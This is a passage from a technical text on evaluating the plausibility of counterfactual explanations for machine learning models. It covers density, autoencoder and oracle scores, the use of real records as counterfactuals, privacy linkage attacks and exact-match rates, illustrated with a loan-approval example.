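A linear model always passes this test. The loan model approves everyone on one side of a flat boundary, so the straight line from D to any approved customer never enters the refused region. D is therefore connected to a record as well as near one.

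### Likelihood under a density model

A density model estimates how thickly the data distribution spreads its probability around each point. The traditional kernel density estimate places a small bump on every record and adds the bumps up, which works poorly with many features. Wielopolski and colleagues use a normalising flow. It starts from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and learns a series of reversible transformations f₁ to f_K that stretch it into the shape of the data. For a counterfactual x′ in target class y′, the log density is

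$$\log p(x'\mid y')=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

Here z is the point that the transformations map to x′, and z_{k−1} is its position just before step k. The determinants correct for stretching, which spreads the same probability over more space. For example, if income = 30 + 10z and z follows a standard bell curve, the density at an income of 30 is the curve's height at z = 0, about 0.4, divided by 10.

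The result is 0.04 per £1,000 of income. If the bank recorded income in pounds, the figure would be 0.00004 and the log density would fall by 6.9, although the customers would be the same. A log density therefore means little on its own, and comparisons make sense only under the same model and scaling.

Wielopolski and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if its density reaches a threshold based on the median density of the training data. This standard is strict, because about half of the real records used to compute the median would count as implausible.

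Density models are also known to have a weakness: they can assign higher likelihood to data unlike their training data than to data like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the density of a typical house number was about 2^3300 times that of a typical animal or vehicle photograph.

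The same thing happened with a model trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

Researchers have offered two fairly compatible explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, so a plain image can score highly whatever it shows. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as most likely when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training set.

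Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the failure to a difference between the inputs with the highest density and the typical ones. If customers have a hundred independent features, each following a standard bell curve, the density is highest for a customer who is exactly average on all hundred. Real customers are above average on some features and below on others, so nearly all of them are about 10 away from that centre. The density at the centre is e^50 times as high as at a distance of 10, but fewer than one customer in a trillion comes within 5 of the centre.

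Their remedy is to check whether the likelihood is close to that of the training data, and to treat an unusually high value as suspicious too. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. For counterfactuals, high likelihood is less misleading when the data have few features. With four features, the density at the centre is only about seven times that at a typical distance. Still, treating a higher log density as better, as Wielopolski and colleagues do in their results, favours bland counterfactuals to some extent. Their search partly avoids this because it stops penalising low density once a counterfactual reaches the threshold.

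### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds familiar kinds of input well, so a large error suggests an unusual one. Van Looveren and Klaise built two scores on this idea, which DFKI's catalogue lists as IM1 and IM2. They require one autoencoder trained on the target class (AE_t), one trained on the original class (AE_o) and one trained on all the data (AE):

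$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_t(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_o(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_t(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means the counterfactual resembles the target class more than the original class. A low IM2 means the target-class autoencoder and the general autoencoder reconstruct the counterfactual similarly.

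IM1 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. A counterfactual whose two errors are both 1 has an IM1 of about 1, and so does one whose errors are both 100, although the second is unlike anything in either class.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows an almost black image that gets a better IM2 score than a legible figure eight, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. The score also depends on how researchers code brightness. Each black pixel adds 0.5 to the denominator if black is −0.5 and white is 0.5, but adds nothing if black is 0.

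Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit images under both codings, training new autoencoders for each. One method's IM2, multiplied by 100, was 0.53 under the first coding and 1.94 under the second. Another method, which produced visibly better digits, scored 1.47 under the second. Anyone who compared 0.53 from one paper with 1.47 from another would pick the wrong method. This mistake is realistic, since two published papers that used different codings report IM2 values roughly ten times apart.

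### Agreement of a second classifier

Adversarial edits often exploit quirks of one particular model. Hvilshøj and colleagues therefore suggested training another classifier o, which they call an oracle, and counting how often it agrees with the explained model f on the set C of counterfactuals:

$$\text{oracle}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbb{1}[f(x')=o(x')]$$

This measures realism only indirectly. A second loan model trained on the same records would probably learn similar weights and approve D too. A good explanation can also score badly. If the bank's model had a fault that the second model didn't, a counterfactual that exposed it would count as a failure.

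For images with several labels each, Hvilshøj and colleagues also proposed the Label Variation Score. It uses a separate classifier o_l for each label l and measures how far that classifier's output moves between the original and the counterfactual:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big[o_l(x)\,\Vert\,o_l(x')\big]$$

The sum runs over the test images X, and d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a counterfactual adds makeup to a face, the makeup classifier should respond strongly and the smile classifier hardly at all. A person still has to decide which other labels may reasonably change.

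*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and uses a whole collection of models. It criticises nearest-record distances and outlier detectors as unreliable substitutes for what it calls epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a shortage of data. With z models h₁ to h_z, and H for entropy,

$$\text{epistemic}(x')=H\!\left(\frac{1}{z}\sum_{i=1}^{z}h_i(x')\right)-\frac{1}{z}\sum_{i=1}^{z}H(h_i(x'))$$

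If one model gives a 90% chance of approval and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both models give 50%, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Approval and rejection are equally likely under both models, and more data would not settle which one occurs.

The result depends on the kind of model in the collection. The paper notes that linear models' predictions become more confident as a point moves away from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. A collection of models like the bank's would confidently approve a 19-year-old with thirty years in the job.

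### An early test on images

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods to test whether the scores could separate good counterfactual images from tiny adversarial edits. Wachter's search makes very small changes. Van Looveren and Klaise's method guides the search with an autoencoder and a typical example of the target class, but its images usually looked no better than Wachter's. The third method, which Hvilshøj and colleagues had developed earlier, uses a generative network and makes larger, more natural-looking changes.

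The comparison included one more score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Take the internal features that a network computes for the real images and for the counterfactuals, and let μ₁, μ₂ be their means and Σ₁, Σ₂ their covariance matrices. Then

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\text{tr}\big[\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\,\big]$$

FID compares two whole collections of images, so it cannot score a single counterfactual. A generator that ignored its input and produced realistic images would still get a good FID.

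The researchers began with an artificial dataset in which ten coloured pixels in a corner determine the label and the digit in the picture is irrelevant. A good counterfactual there changes only the corner. All the scores put the generative method first, and it did leave the digits alone. Real digits and faces gave a less tidy picture. Lower is better in every column except the last:

| Images and method | Size of change (L1 + L2) | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Second classifier agrees |
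| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, Wachter's search | 16 | 1.06 | 2.46 | 25 | 48% |
| Digits, guided search | 43 | 1.04 | 1.94 | 174 | 39% |
| Digits, generative | 99 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 38 | 92% |
| Faces, Wachter's search | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces, guided search | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces, generative | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

On digits, the generative method scores better on IM1 and IM2, while the tiny edits score better on FID. On faces, all three rankings reverse, though the tiny edits lead only slightly on IM1 and IM2. So none of these three scores reliably detects an adversarial edit. The tiny edits always score better on the size of the change, as expected.

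Only the second classifier ranks the generative method first on both digits and faces. But the method's lead on faces is small, because the classifier also accepted 83% of the tiny edits. The classifier's results also aren't very stable. When the researchers changed the brightness coding of the digits and retrained it, its agreement with Wachter's search rose from 48% to 73% for the same counterfactuals.

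Two features of the design limit what the comparison can show. The researchers judged by eye which images were good, and the generative method explained a different network than the other two methods did. The table is therefore better evidence about the scores than about the methods.

### How far the scores agree

If different plausibility scores all estimate the same property, they should at least rank counterfactuals similarly. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested this in *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026). They used five methods to search for counterfactuals on nine networks, six trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and three on CIFAR-10, covering every possible target class with 100 images for each.

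They used IM1, IM2 and a version of Altmeyer and colleagues' mean distance. For the last of these, they replaced the distance with structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They kept the name "implausibility", but a higher value now means a more plausible image. They also introduced a score of their own based on Moran's I, a statistic from geography:

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

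Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i, x̄ is the average brightness and n is the number of pixels. The weight w_ij is 1 if two pixels touch, even at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. The score is close to 1 for smooth patches and close to 0 for random noise. A fine chequerboard also scores near 0, because each pixel matches its four diagonal neighbours and differs from the other four. The score can detect a speckled image, but it can't detect a smooth picture of something impossible because it uses no training data.

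Kareem and colleagues then computed rank correlations over all the counterfactuals that had reached their target class:

| Pair of scores | Perfect agreement | MNIST (22,877 images) | CIFAR-10 (12,353 images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IM1 and mean similarity | −1 | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and mean similarity | 1 | 0.262 | 0.17 |

IM1 and mean similarity are practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.014. This is statistically significant, but with nearly 23,000 images even a tiny correlation would be. Moran's I correlates somewhat more strongly with mean similarity, mainly because one method, the guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise, scored badly on both. Kareem and colleagues found that the agreement did not extend to the other methods.

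The CIFAR-10 figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because a similarity score that is close to zero for every method can't agree well with any other measure. Mean similarity was between −0.007 and 0.011 for every method, presumably because two photographs of different trucks have almost no structure in common.

On MNIST, the guided search had the best average IM1 of the five methods and the worst average IM2, mean similarity and Moran's I. Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM1 together with this method, whose search is already designed to keep an autoencoder's error low. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns of a similar circularity, in which a flawed distance both guides the search and scores the result, so the evaluation can be highly misleading.

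Scores for tabular data can disagree just as badly. Bilkhoo and colleagues computed both LOF and the mean distance to the closest 10% of the target class for counterfactuals about Californian house prices. Two settings of their own method gave mean distances of 0.15 and 0.16, but LOF classed about 10% of the counterfactuals as outliers under one setting and 63% under the other. Altmeyer and colleagues' method and a plain search for the nearest counterfactual gave mean distances of 0.20 and 0.21, but LOF classed about 80% of the first method's counterfactuals as outliers and 31% of the second's. The two scores can disagree because a point can be fairly close to a large group of houses and still lie in a gap that is wide for that group.

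## Using real records as counterfactuals

Plausibility scores estimate whether a counterfactual resembles real cases. A method can skip the estimate and return a real case, as the bank did when it copied C from its files. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argue that such cases are "real experiences" and therefore inherently plausible.

A real record contains a possible combination of values, because at least one person has had it. It also preserves dependencies between features, including ones that nobody has thought to look for. The bank therefore doesn't need a rule about how early people start work, a covariance matrix or a density model, and it avoids the errors each can introduce. Individual values are also more realistic. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) gives the example of an explanation that a house would need 2.32 bedrooms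 to sell for more. A search that adjusts numbers freely can produce that answer, but no house in the records has 2.32 bedrooms. All of this assumes that the records are accurate.

### Retrieving the nearest record

The simplest native method returns the nearest record that gets the chosen output:

$$x'=\arg\min_{a\in R,\ f(a)=y'} d(x,a)$$

The nearest unlike neighbour is the record a in the set of records R that is closest to the original input and satisfies f(a) = y′. This condition concerns the model's present output, not the bank's past decision. If the bank once approved a customer whom its model would now refuse, that customer's record isn't a valid counterfactual.

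Suppose the bank's approved customers include C and the 22-year-old from the previous section, who has the applicant's income and debt and four years in the job. Under L1, the 22-year-old is 6 away from the applicant and C is 14 away, so the bank returns the 22-year-old. This is a very good answer because it is D with the age corrected, and the applicant could match it just by waiting. L1 ignores the link between age and time in the job, but a real customer's record reflects it.

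The result depends on which customers are in the records. Without the 22-year-old, the bank would return C, and the explanation would include debt and income. The result also still depends on the distance metric. Under L1/MAD, the 22-year-old is 1.88 away and C is 1.90 away, but C would be closer if the MAD of debt were 7 instead of 6.

Sometimes no suitable record exists. In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) tested DiCE-KDTree, which returns records from the training data. They took the most average person in a US census dataset of about 49,000 people and ruled out changes to marital status, race, sex and native country. The method found no valid record. For the most average applicant in a German credit dataset, it found four of the five records they asked for.

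Yuan and colleagues conclude that synthetic counterfactuals are preferable, partly because the native method had poor average scores. I would not rely on those averages. The distance from a native counterfactual to the nearest record should be zero, but the paper reports 8.000 for the census data and 13.000 for the credit data. These values match the number of categorical features in each dataset, so the software may have counted identical categories as different.

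### Paths through the records

A record may be close to the applicant and still be out of reach. *FACE* looks for a chain of other records that leads from one to the other. It links every pair of records that are no more than a chosen distance apart, and gives each link a cost. In the paper's experiments the cost was

$$w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot d(x_i,x_j)$$

where p̂ is the estimated density halfway between the two records. Long steps cost more, and so do steps through sparse regions. For example, a step of length 2 through a density of 0.05 costs 3.0 × 2 = 6.0, while a step of length 3 through a density of 0.3 costs 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The longer route is cheaper.

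The user sets a minimum density for the counterfactual and a minimum confidence for the model's output there. The paper includes the second limit because a borrower whom the model approves with little certainty may default on the loan. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the shortest route to a record that meets both limits. The user can also delete links, such as those that make a person younger or require an unwanted divorce.

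Unlike plain retrieval, FACE therefore needs a density estimate or a substitute based on neighbouring records. The logarithm also makes the costs depend on units. The density of 0.04 per £1,000 from the previous section becomes 40 per £1 million, which makes the cost negative, and the shortest-path algorithm doesn't allow negative costs.

The paper's tests of FACE used an artificial dataset and handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight by way of several other zeros. Neither test involved people who changed over time. A chain of customers aged 20, 21 and 22, each with less debt than the last, could be three people who borrowed different amounts and never repaid anything.

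### How rare good records are

Keane and Smyth use the example of an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving to illustrate another problem. A man of 80 kg who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. In one record, a man whose other details were the same drank the six units over an hour and a half and was under the limit. In another, a woman of the same weight drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach and was also under it. Both records are real, but the woman's differs from the man's case in four ways, and he can't tell which of them mattered.

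Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the original in at most two features. They take this limit from research on how people learn categories, and they acknowledge that it needs more testing with users. To find out how often datasets contain good counterfactuals, they took 20 well-known datasets, paired cases from different classes and counted the features that differed. These are six of their rows:

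| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs | 1 differs | 2 differ | 3 differ | 4 differ | More |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 19 million | 0% | 1.5% | 23% | 3% | 72% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 7,500 | 0% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 91% | – |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 855,300 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 94.9% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 15.6 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
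| German credit | 914 | 20 | 177,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 10,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Good pairs made up less than 1% of the total in every dataset except blood alcohol.

The table makes the shortage look worse than it is because it counts pairs rather than people. If every refused applicant had exactly one good match among 500 approved customers, everyone could get a good explanation, but only 0.2% of the pairs would be good. Rounding also hides some good pairs. In the abalone data, a reported 0.0% could still mean more than 7,000 of them.

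The count also requires numbers to match exactly, so incomes of £28,000 and £28,001 count as different. When Keane and Smyth allowed a small tolerance, just over 20% of the abalone cases had a good counterfactual, but only 4% of those in a liver disease dataset did. The average across the five datasets in their second experiment was about 11%, which is still too low for a bank that has to explain every refusal.

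### Adapting native counterfactuals

Keane and Smyth's solution is to use the few good pairs as templates. Suppose the bank has records of two 23-year-olds who both earn 28 and owe 12. One has been in the job for a year and scores 24, which means a refusal. The other has four years in the job and scores 30, which means approval. To explain a new refusal, the method works as follows:

1. Find the pair whose refused member is most similar to the applicant.
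2. Copy the values that differ within the pair from its approved member, and take everything else from the applicant.
3. Run the model on the result.
4. If the model still refuses, try the values of the same features from other approved records, starting with those nearest to the applicant.

For the 19-year-old, the only value to copy is the four years in the job, so the result is D. The model approves D, and each of its values comes from a real person, but the method has copied the four years without the age that made them possible.

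Smyth and Keane call a synthetic counterfactual *endogenous* if every value in it occurs in some record, and *exogenous* if it may contain new values. Allowing only endogenous counterfactuals rules out the 2.32 bedrooms but not D. NICE, an algorithm that copies values from the nearest unlike neighbour until the model's output changes, has the same limitation.

Adaptation greatly increases the number of cases with a good counterfactual. In the 2020 experiment, the average share of such cases rose from about 11% to just over 40% with the first three steps, and to almost 94% with the fourth. The 2021 version uses several template pairs for each case instead of one. With enough pairs, it found a good counterfactual for more than 80% of cases in each of ten datasets, almost twice the average for the single-pair version.

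These percentages measure validity and sparsity, not realism. As a stand-in for plausibility, Smyth and Keane divide the distance between the new counterfactual and the original by the distance within the template pair. For D, this ratio is 3 divided by 3, or 1, so D is as far from the original as the two template records are from each other. They consider tests for unusual combinations irrelevant to a method that uses only naturally occurring values, but D suggests that such tests are relevant.

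### Real records as test questions

Real neighbours are also useful when nobody has to act on them. One way to test a language model's explanation of its own decision is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) took those cases from real datasets. They call the cases counterfactuals, although the model's answer doesn't have to change.

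In one task, a language model is given a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features (a Hamming distance of at most 2). A second model, the predictor, is given both patients' descriptions and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer for the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

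They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, 18 models to be explained and five predictors. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made the predictions worse. The lowest and highest results are in this table, along with two of the strongest models in the study, which date from late 2025:

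| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

For Gemma, the explanations raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points out of a possible 29.6, which is 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues give three reasons for preferring observed records to synthetic edits. Edits that change one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation covers combinations of features. Random word insertions and unrestricted rewrites by a language model often produce irrelevant or incoherent cases, and when the researchers applied one earlier editing method to breast cancer patients, the results were medically inconsistent. Finally, if a test case is too different from the original, the predictor has to guess what information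 the model has about the world. For example, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea may compare their weights. Predicting whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

They found 7,000 close pairs, many more than Keane and Smyth did, but they first sorted numbers into broad bands, such as ages 40 to 50, and didn't require the two cases to have different outcomes. One of the seven datasets consists of invented dilemmas about whom a car should hit, so its records aren't observations of real events. NSG was lowest on that dataset, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

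Even with real test cases, the accuracy gain from explanations is hard to interpret. Without explanations, the three weaker predictors predicted a change in 30% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. The explanations roughly halved this error rate, so part of the gain comes from correcting a bias toward predicting a change. The two stronger predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

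The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from any sensible explanation of the answer. The rest is better evidence that models have some information about their own decisions.

### The person behind the record

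A bank that uses a real record as a counterfactual gives one customer's details to another. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) shows how someone could exploit this in an "explanation linkage attack". *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) illustrates the attack with the example of Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman who lives in Brussels, earns $50,000 and is refused credit. According to the explanation, she would have received credit if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

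Lisa adds these differences to her own details and gets a single woman of 24 in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If she knows that Fiona is the only customer of that age and sex in Antwerp, she learns Fiona's income and relationship status, even though the lender removed all names and disclosed only the differences.

The attacker needs a list of the people in the dataset with their *quasi-identifiers*, details such as age, sex and city that outsiders may know and that together can identify someone. Voter lists can supply some of these details. The danger depends on how many people share the same details. Goethals found that 3% of people in the Adult census dataset had a unique combination, compared with 84% in the German credit data, where she counted eight features as quasi-identifiers.

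She proposes making the explanation k-anonymous, so that its quasi-identifiers match at least k people in the training data. Lisa would then hear about a woman aged 24 to 27 in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Three customers (Fiona, Gina and Ingrid) match that age range, sex and city.

But the model refuses Ingrid, who is 26 and earns $60,000, so the explanation is no longer valid throughout its range. Goethals measures this problem with *pureness*, which is the share of the value combinations covered by the explanation for which the model gives the chosen output. Here the model approves ages 24 and 25 and refuses 26 and 27, so pureness is 50%.

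The example also shows how little protection k-anonymity can give. Fiona and Ingrid are both single and earn $60,000, while Gina is married and earns $80,000. Someone who applies the explanation to any one of the three will be right two times out of three. Goethals acknowledges that k-anonymity is weak when people in a group have similar private details or when an attacker can combine several explanations.

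With k set to 10, average pureness on six real datasets was between 85% and 100%. Goethals also tried anonymising the whole dataset first and taking explanations from that. Pureness was then lower on five of the six datasets, falling as low as 64%, and the explanations were vaguer on all six. Even with her method, explanations became vaguer for minority groups than for majority groups in five datasets, because fewer people have the same details as them. An applicant may still prefer a vaguer explanation if it tells them that becoming a teacher or a nurse would work equally well.

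*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that making the output of several methods 2-anonymous usually protected sensitive details better but greatly reduced validity. Many attacks of another type still succeeded against DiCE. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) instead addresses the privacy of the applicant who asks for the nearest record.

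### Copying as a fault

Researchers who generate synthetic data want it to be realistic but also new. They treat output that is too close to the training records as a sign of overfitting and a possible data leak. A native counterfactual is itself a real record, so its distance to the nearest record is zero, which is a perfect score for realism but the worst possible result by the standard for new data.

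Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, applied the tests for synthetic data to counterfactuals. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Their attacker had no access to the model, only a collection of counterfactuals and some other records from the same population. The table gives the probability that the attack ranked a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is guesswork:

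| Dataset | DiCE-KDTree (native) | NICE | DiCE (gradient search) | Wachter's search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| Heloc (credit) | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult (income) | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS (income) | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals leak more information. The Heloc results fit that conclusion, but the differences are small. The Compas results contradict it, since the attack worked best on counterfactuals from Wachter's search, which had not reproduced any training records. On the datasets other than Compas, the attack did little better than guessing.

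Synthetic counterfactuals aren't automatically safe either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes attacks based on the distance between a person's record and their counterfactual. The best result it reports for these attacks is 0.679 on the same scale, while several other combinations of dataset and method were close to random guessing.

These averages are a poor measure of the privacy risk from native counterfactuals. Babaei and colleagues tested a random sample of the training records, many of which had presumably never been returned as explanations. Anyone who receives a native counterfactual and understands the method knows that the record is in the bank's data and can see every value in it. An attack can therefore do about as well as guessing on average even though the bank has fully exposed the few customers whose records it returned.

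## What an exact-match rate measures

C is realistic because a customer has already had that exact combination of values. This suggests a test for methods that build their own counterfactuals: count how many of the results coincide with a real record. If G is a set of counterfactuals and R is a set of records,

$$\text{exact-match rate}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x'\in G}\mathbb{1}[x'\in R]$$

An exact-match rate measures the share of counterfactuals whose distance to the nearest record is zero, so any greater distance counts as a failure.

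One advantage of the zero threshold is that L1, L2 and Gower distance all produce the same exact-match rate, whatever the units, because each gives 0 for identical cases and more than 0 for any others. Another is that a matching record has the same features as the counterfactual, so the model must give both the same output. A valid counterfactual can therefore never match someone whom the model refuses.

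The disadvantage of an exact-match rate is that it counts all misses the same. Under L1, A is 12 away from the nearest approved record and D is 3 away, but both are misses. Only C matches, so a method that produced A, B, C and D would have an exact-match rate of 25%. The rate also doesn't distinguish A, an ordinary young worker, from D, who would have started the job at about 15.

### Who reports it

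Papers on counterfactuals rarely seem to report this rate. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, describes its measures of realism as based on density and outliers. The nearest thing to an exact-match rate comes from Babaei and colleagues, who treated matches as a privacy risk. They counted how many identical training records each counterfactual had, on average:

| Dataset | Features | DiCE-KDTree (native) | NICE | DiCE (gradient search) | Wachter's search |
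| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compas (reoffending) | 8 | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Adult (income) | 9 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| ACS (income) | 10 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Heloc (credit) | 23 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are the average number of records each counterfactual matched, not the share of counterfactuals that matched. One counterfactual with a common profile can match many records, so we can't tell from the 3.02 how many of NICE's counterfactuals matched any. For the 0.11, the share is at most 11%, because each counterfactual that matched adds at least 1 to the total.

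NICE's exact-match rate falls from 3.02 on Compas to 0.00 on Heloc with the same algorithm. Compas has eight features and Heloc has 23, so a counterfactual on Heloc has many more ways to differ from every record. The zeros for Wachter's search may occur because Babaei and colleagues' version treats every feature as a number and can return fractions where the records contain only whole numbers. For example, an income of 34.2 can't match any record if the bank records incomes in whole thousands.

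DiCE-KDTree returns training records, so each of its counterfactuals should have at least one match, but an average of 0.81 means that at least 19% had none. A rounding or conversion step could have caused this, since even the smallest difference prevents a copy from matching exactly.

Researchers who work with event logs use other measures. An event log is a collection of traces, each of which lists the steps in one case, such as a loan application. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2024) measures a counterfactual's distance to the closest known trace. It also checks whether the counterfactual still obeys the ordering rules that the original trace obeyed, for example that an application must exist before anyone submits documents for it. Its "hit rate" is the number of counterfactuals a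 method returns divided by the number requested, so it doesn't measure matching. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) reports a "plausible rate", the percentage of counterfactual traces that break none of the rules that hold throughout the data.

The measures in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) include a similarity score for pairs of molecules and the share of inputs that have a counterfactual within a chosen distance. Both can compare counterfactuals with the original inputs, but neither requires a counterfactual to match another real molecule.

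DFKI's *Output Similarity* describes a looser match, in which the model's output for the counterfactual must be close to its output for at least one training record of the target class. The loan model gives a score of 82 both to a 19-year-old with thirty years in the job, an income of 28 and a debt of 12, and to a new employee with an income of 88 and the same debt. If the new employee is in the training data, the 19-year-old counts as a match despite being an impossible case.

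The exact-match rate is much more common in research on synthetic data, where a low value is good. *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (2026) calls it "exact overlap" and uses it to evaluate privacy. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (2023) calls it "identical match share", and *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) lists "replicated uniques" and "unique exact match" as further names. In *PSyGenTAB* (2026), a system for generating synthetic patient records, duplicates of training records lower the privacy score.

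There seems to be no published consensus on how to interpret the exact-match rate as a measure of realism, so the argument against using it that way has to rest on reasoning about probability.

### Why real cases are usually missing

Suppose that one person in 100,000 has a certain profile, meaning a certain combination of values on every feature. In a country of 50 million adults, 500 people have it, so it is clearly realistic. A single record, drawn at random, lacks this profile with probability 1 − p, where p is 1/100,000. For n independent records, the probability that they all lack it is (1 − p)^n, so

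$$P(\text{the profile appears})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With 10,000 records, a counterfactual that describes those 500 people would have about a 9.5% chance of matching a record. The bank would need about 69,000 records for a 50% chance of a match and about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

The formula also assumes that the records are a random sample of the population. If few young people apply to this bank, a profile that is common among the country's 19-year-olds can be even rarer in the bank's records than in the population.

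Some profiles are more common than others, so a single value of p doesn't give the expected overall rate. A perfect sampler would provide that benchmark by always returning a new, real case from the same distribution as the records. Its exact-match rate is the chance that a new person has the same profile as someone already on file.

We can estimate this chance from the records themselves. Take one record out and check whether it matches any of those that remain. It will do so unless its profile occurs only once in the dataset. If N₁ is the number of records whose profile occurs only once, then

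$$\text{expected match rate}\approx 1-\frac{N_1}{n}$$

By the Good–Turing estimate, if 6,000 of the bank's 10,000 records are unique, about 40% of new applicants will match an existing record. A perfect sampler would therefore have an exact-match rate of about 40%, even though every case it returned would be real.

The event logs that Buliga and colleagues used show how widely this ceiling can vary. They list the number of traces in each log and the number of different sequences of steps. In the smallest log, 577 traces contain 576 different sequences, so one sequence occurs twice and 575 occur once. The estimate is 1 − 575/577, or 0.35%. For the other logs, the totals don't determine exactly how many sequences occur once, but they do set limits:

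| Event log | Traces | Different sequences | Expected score of a perfect sampler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
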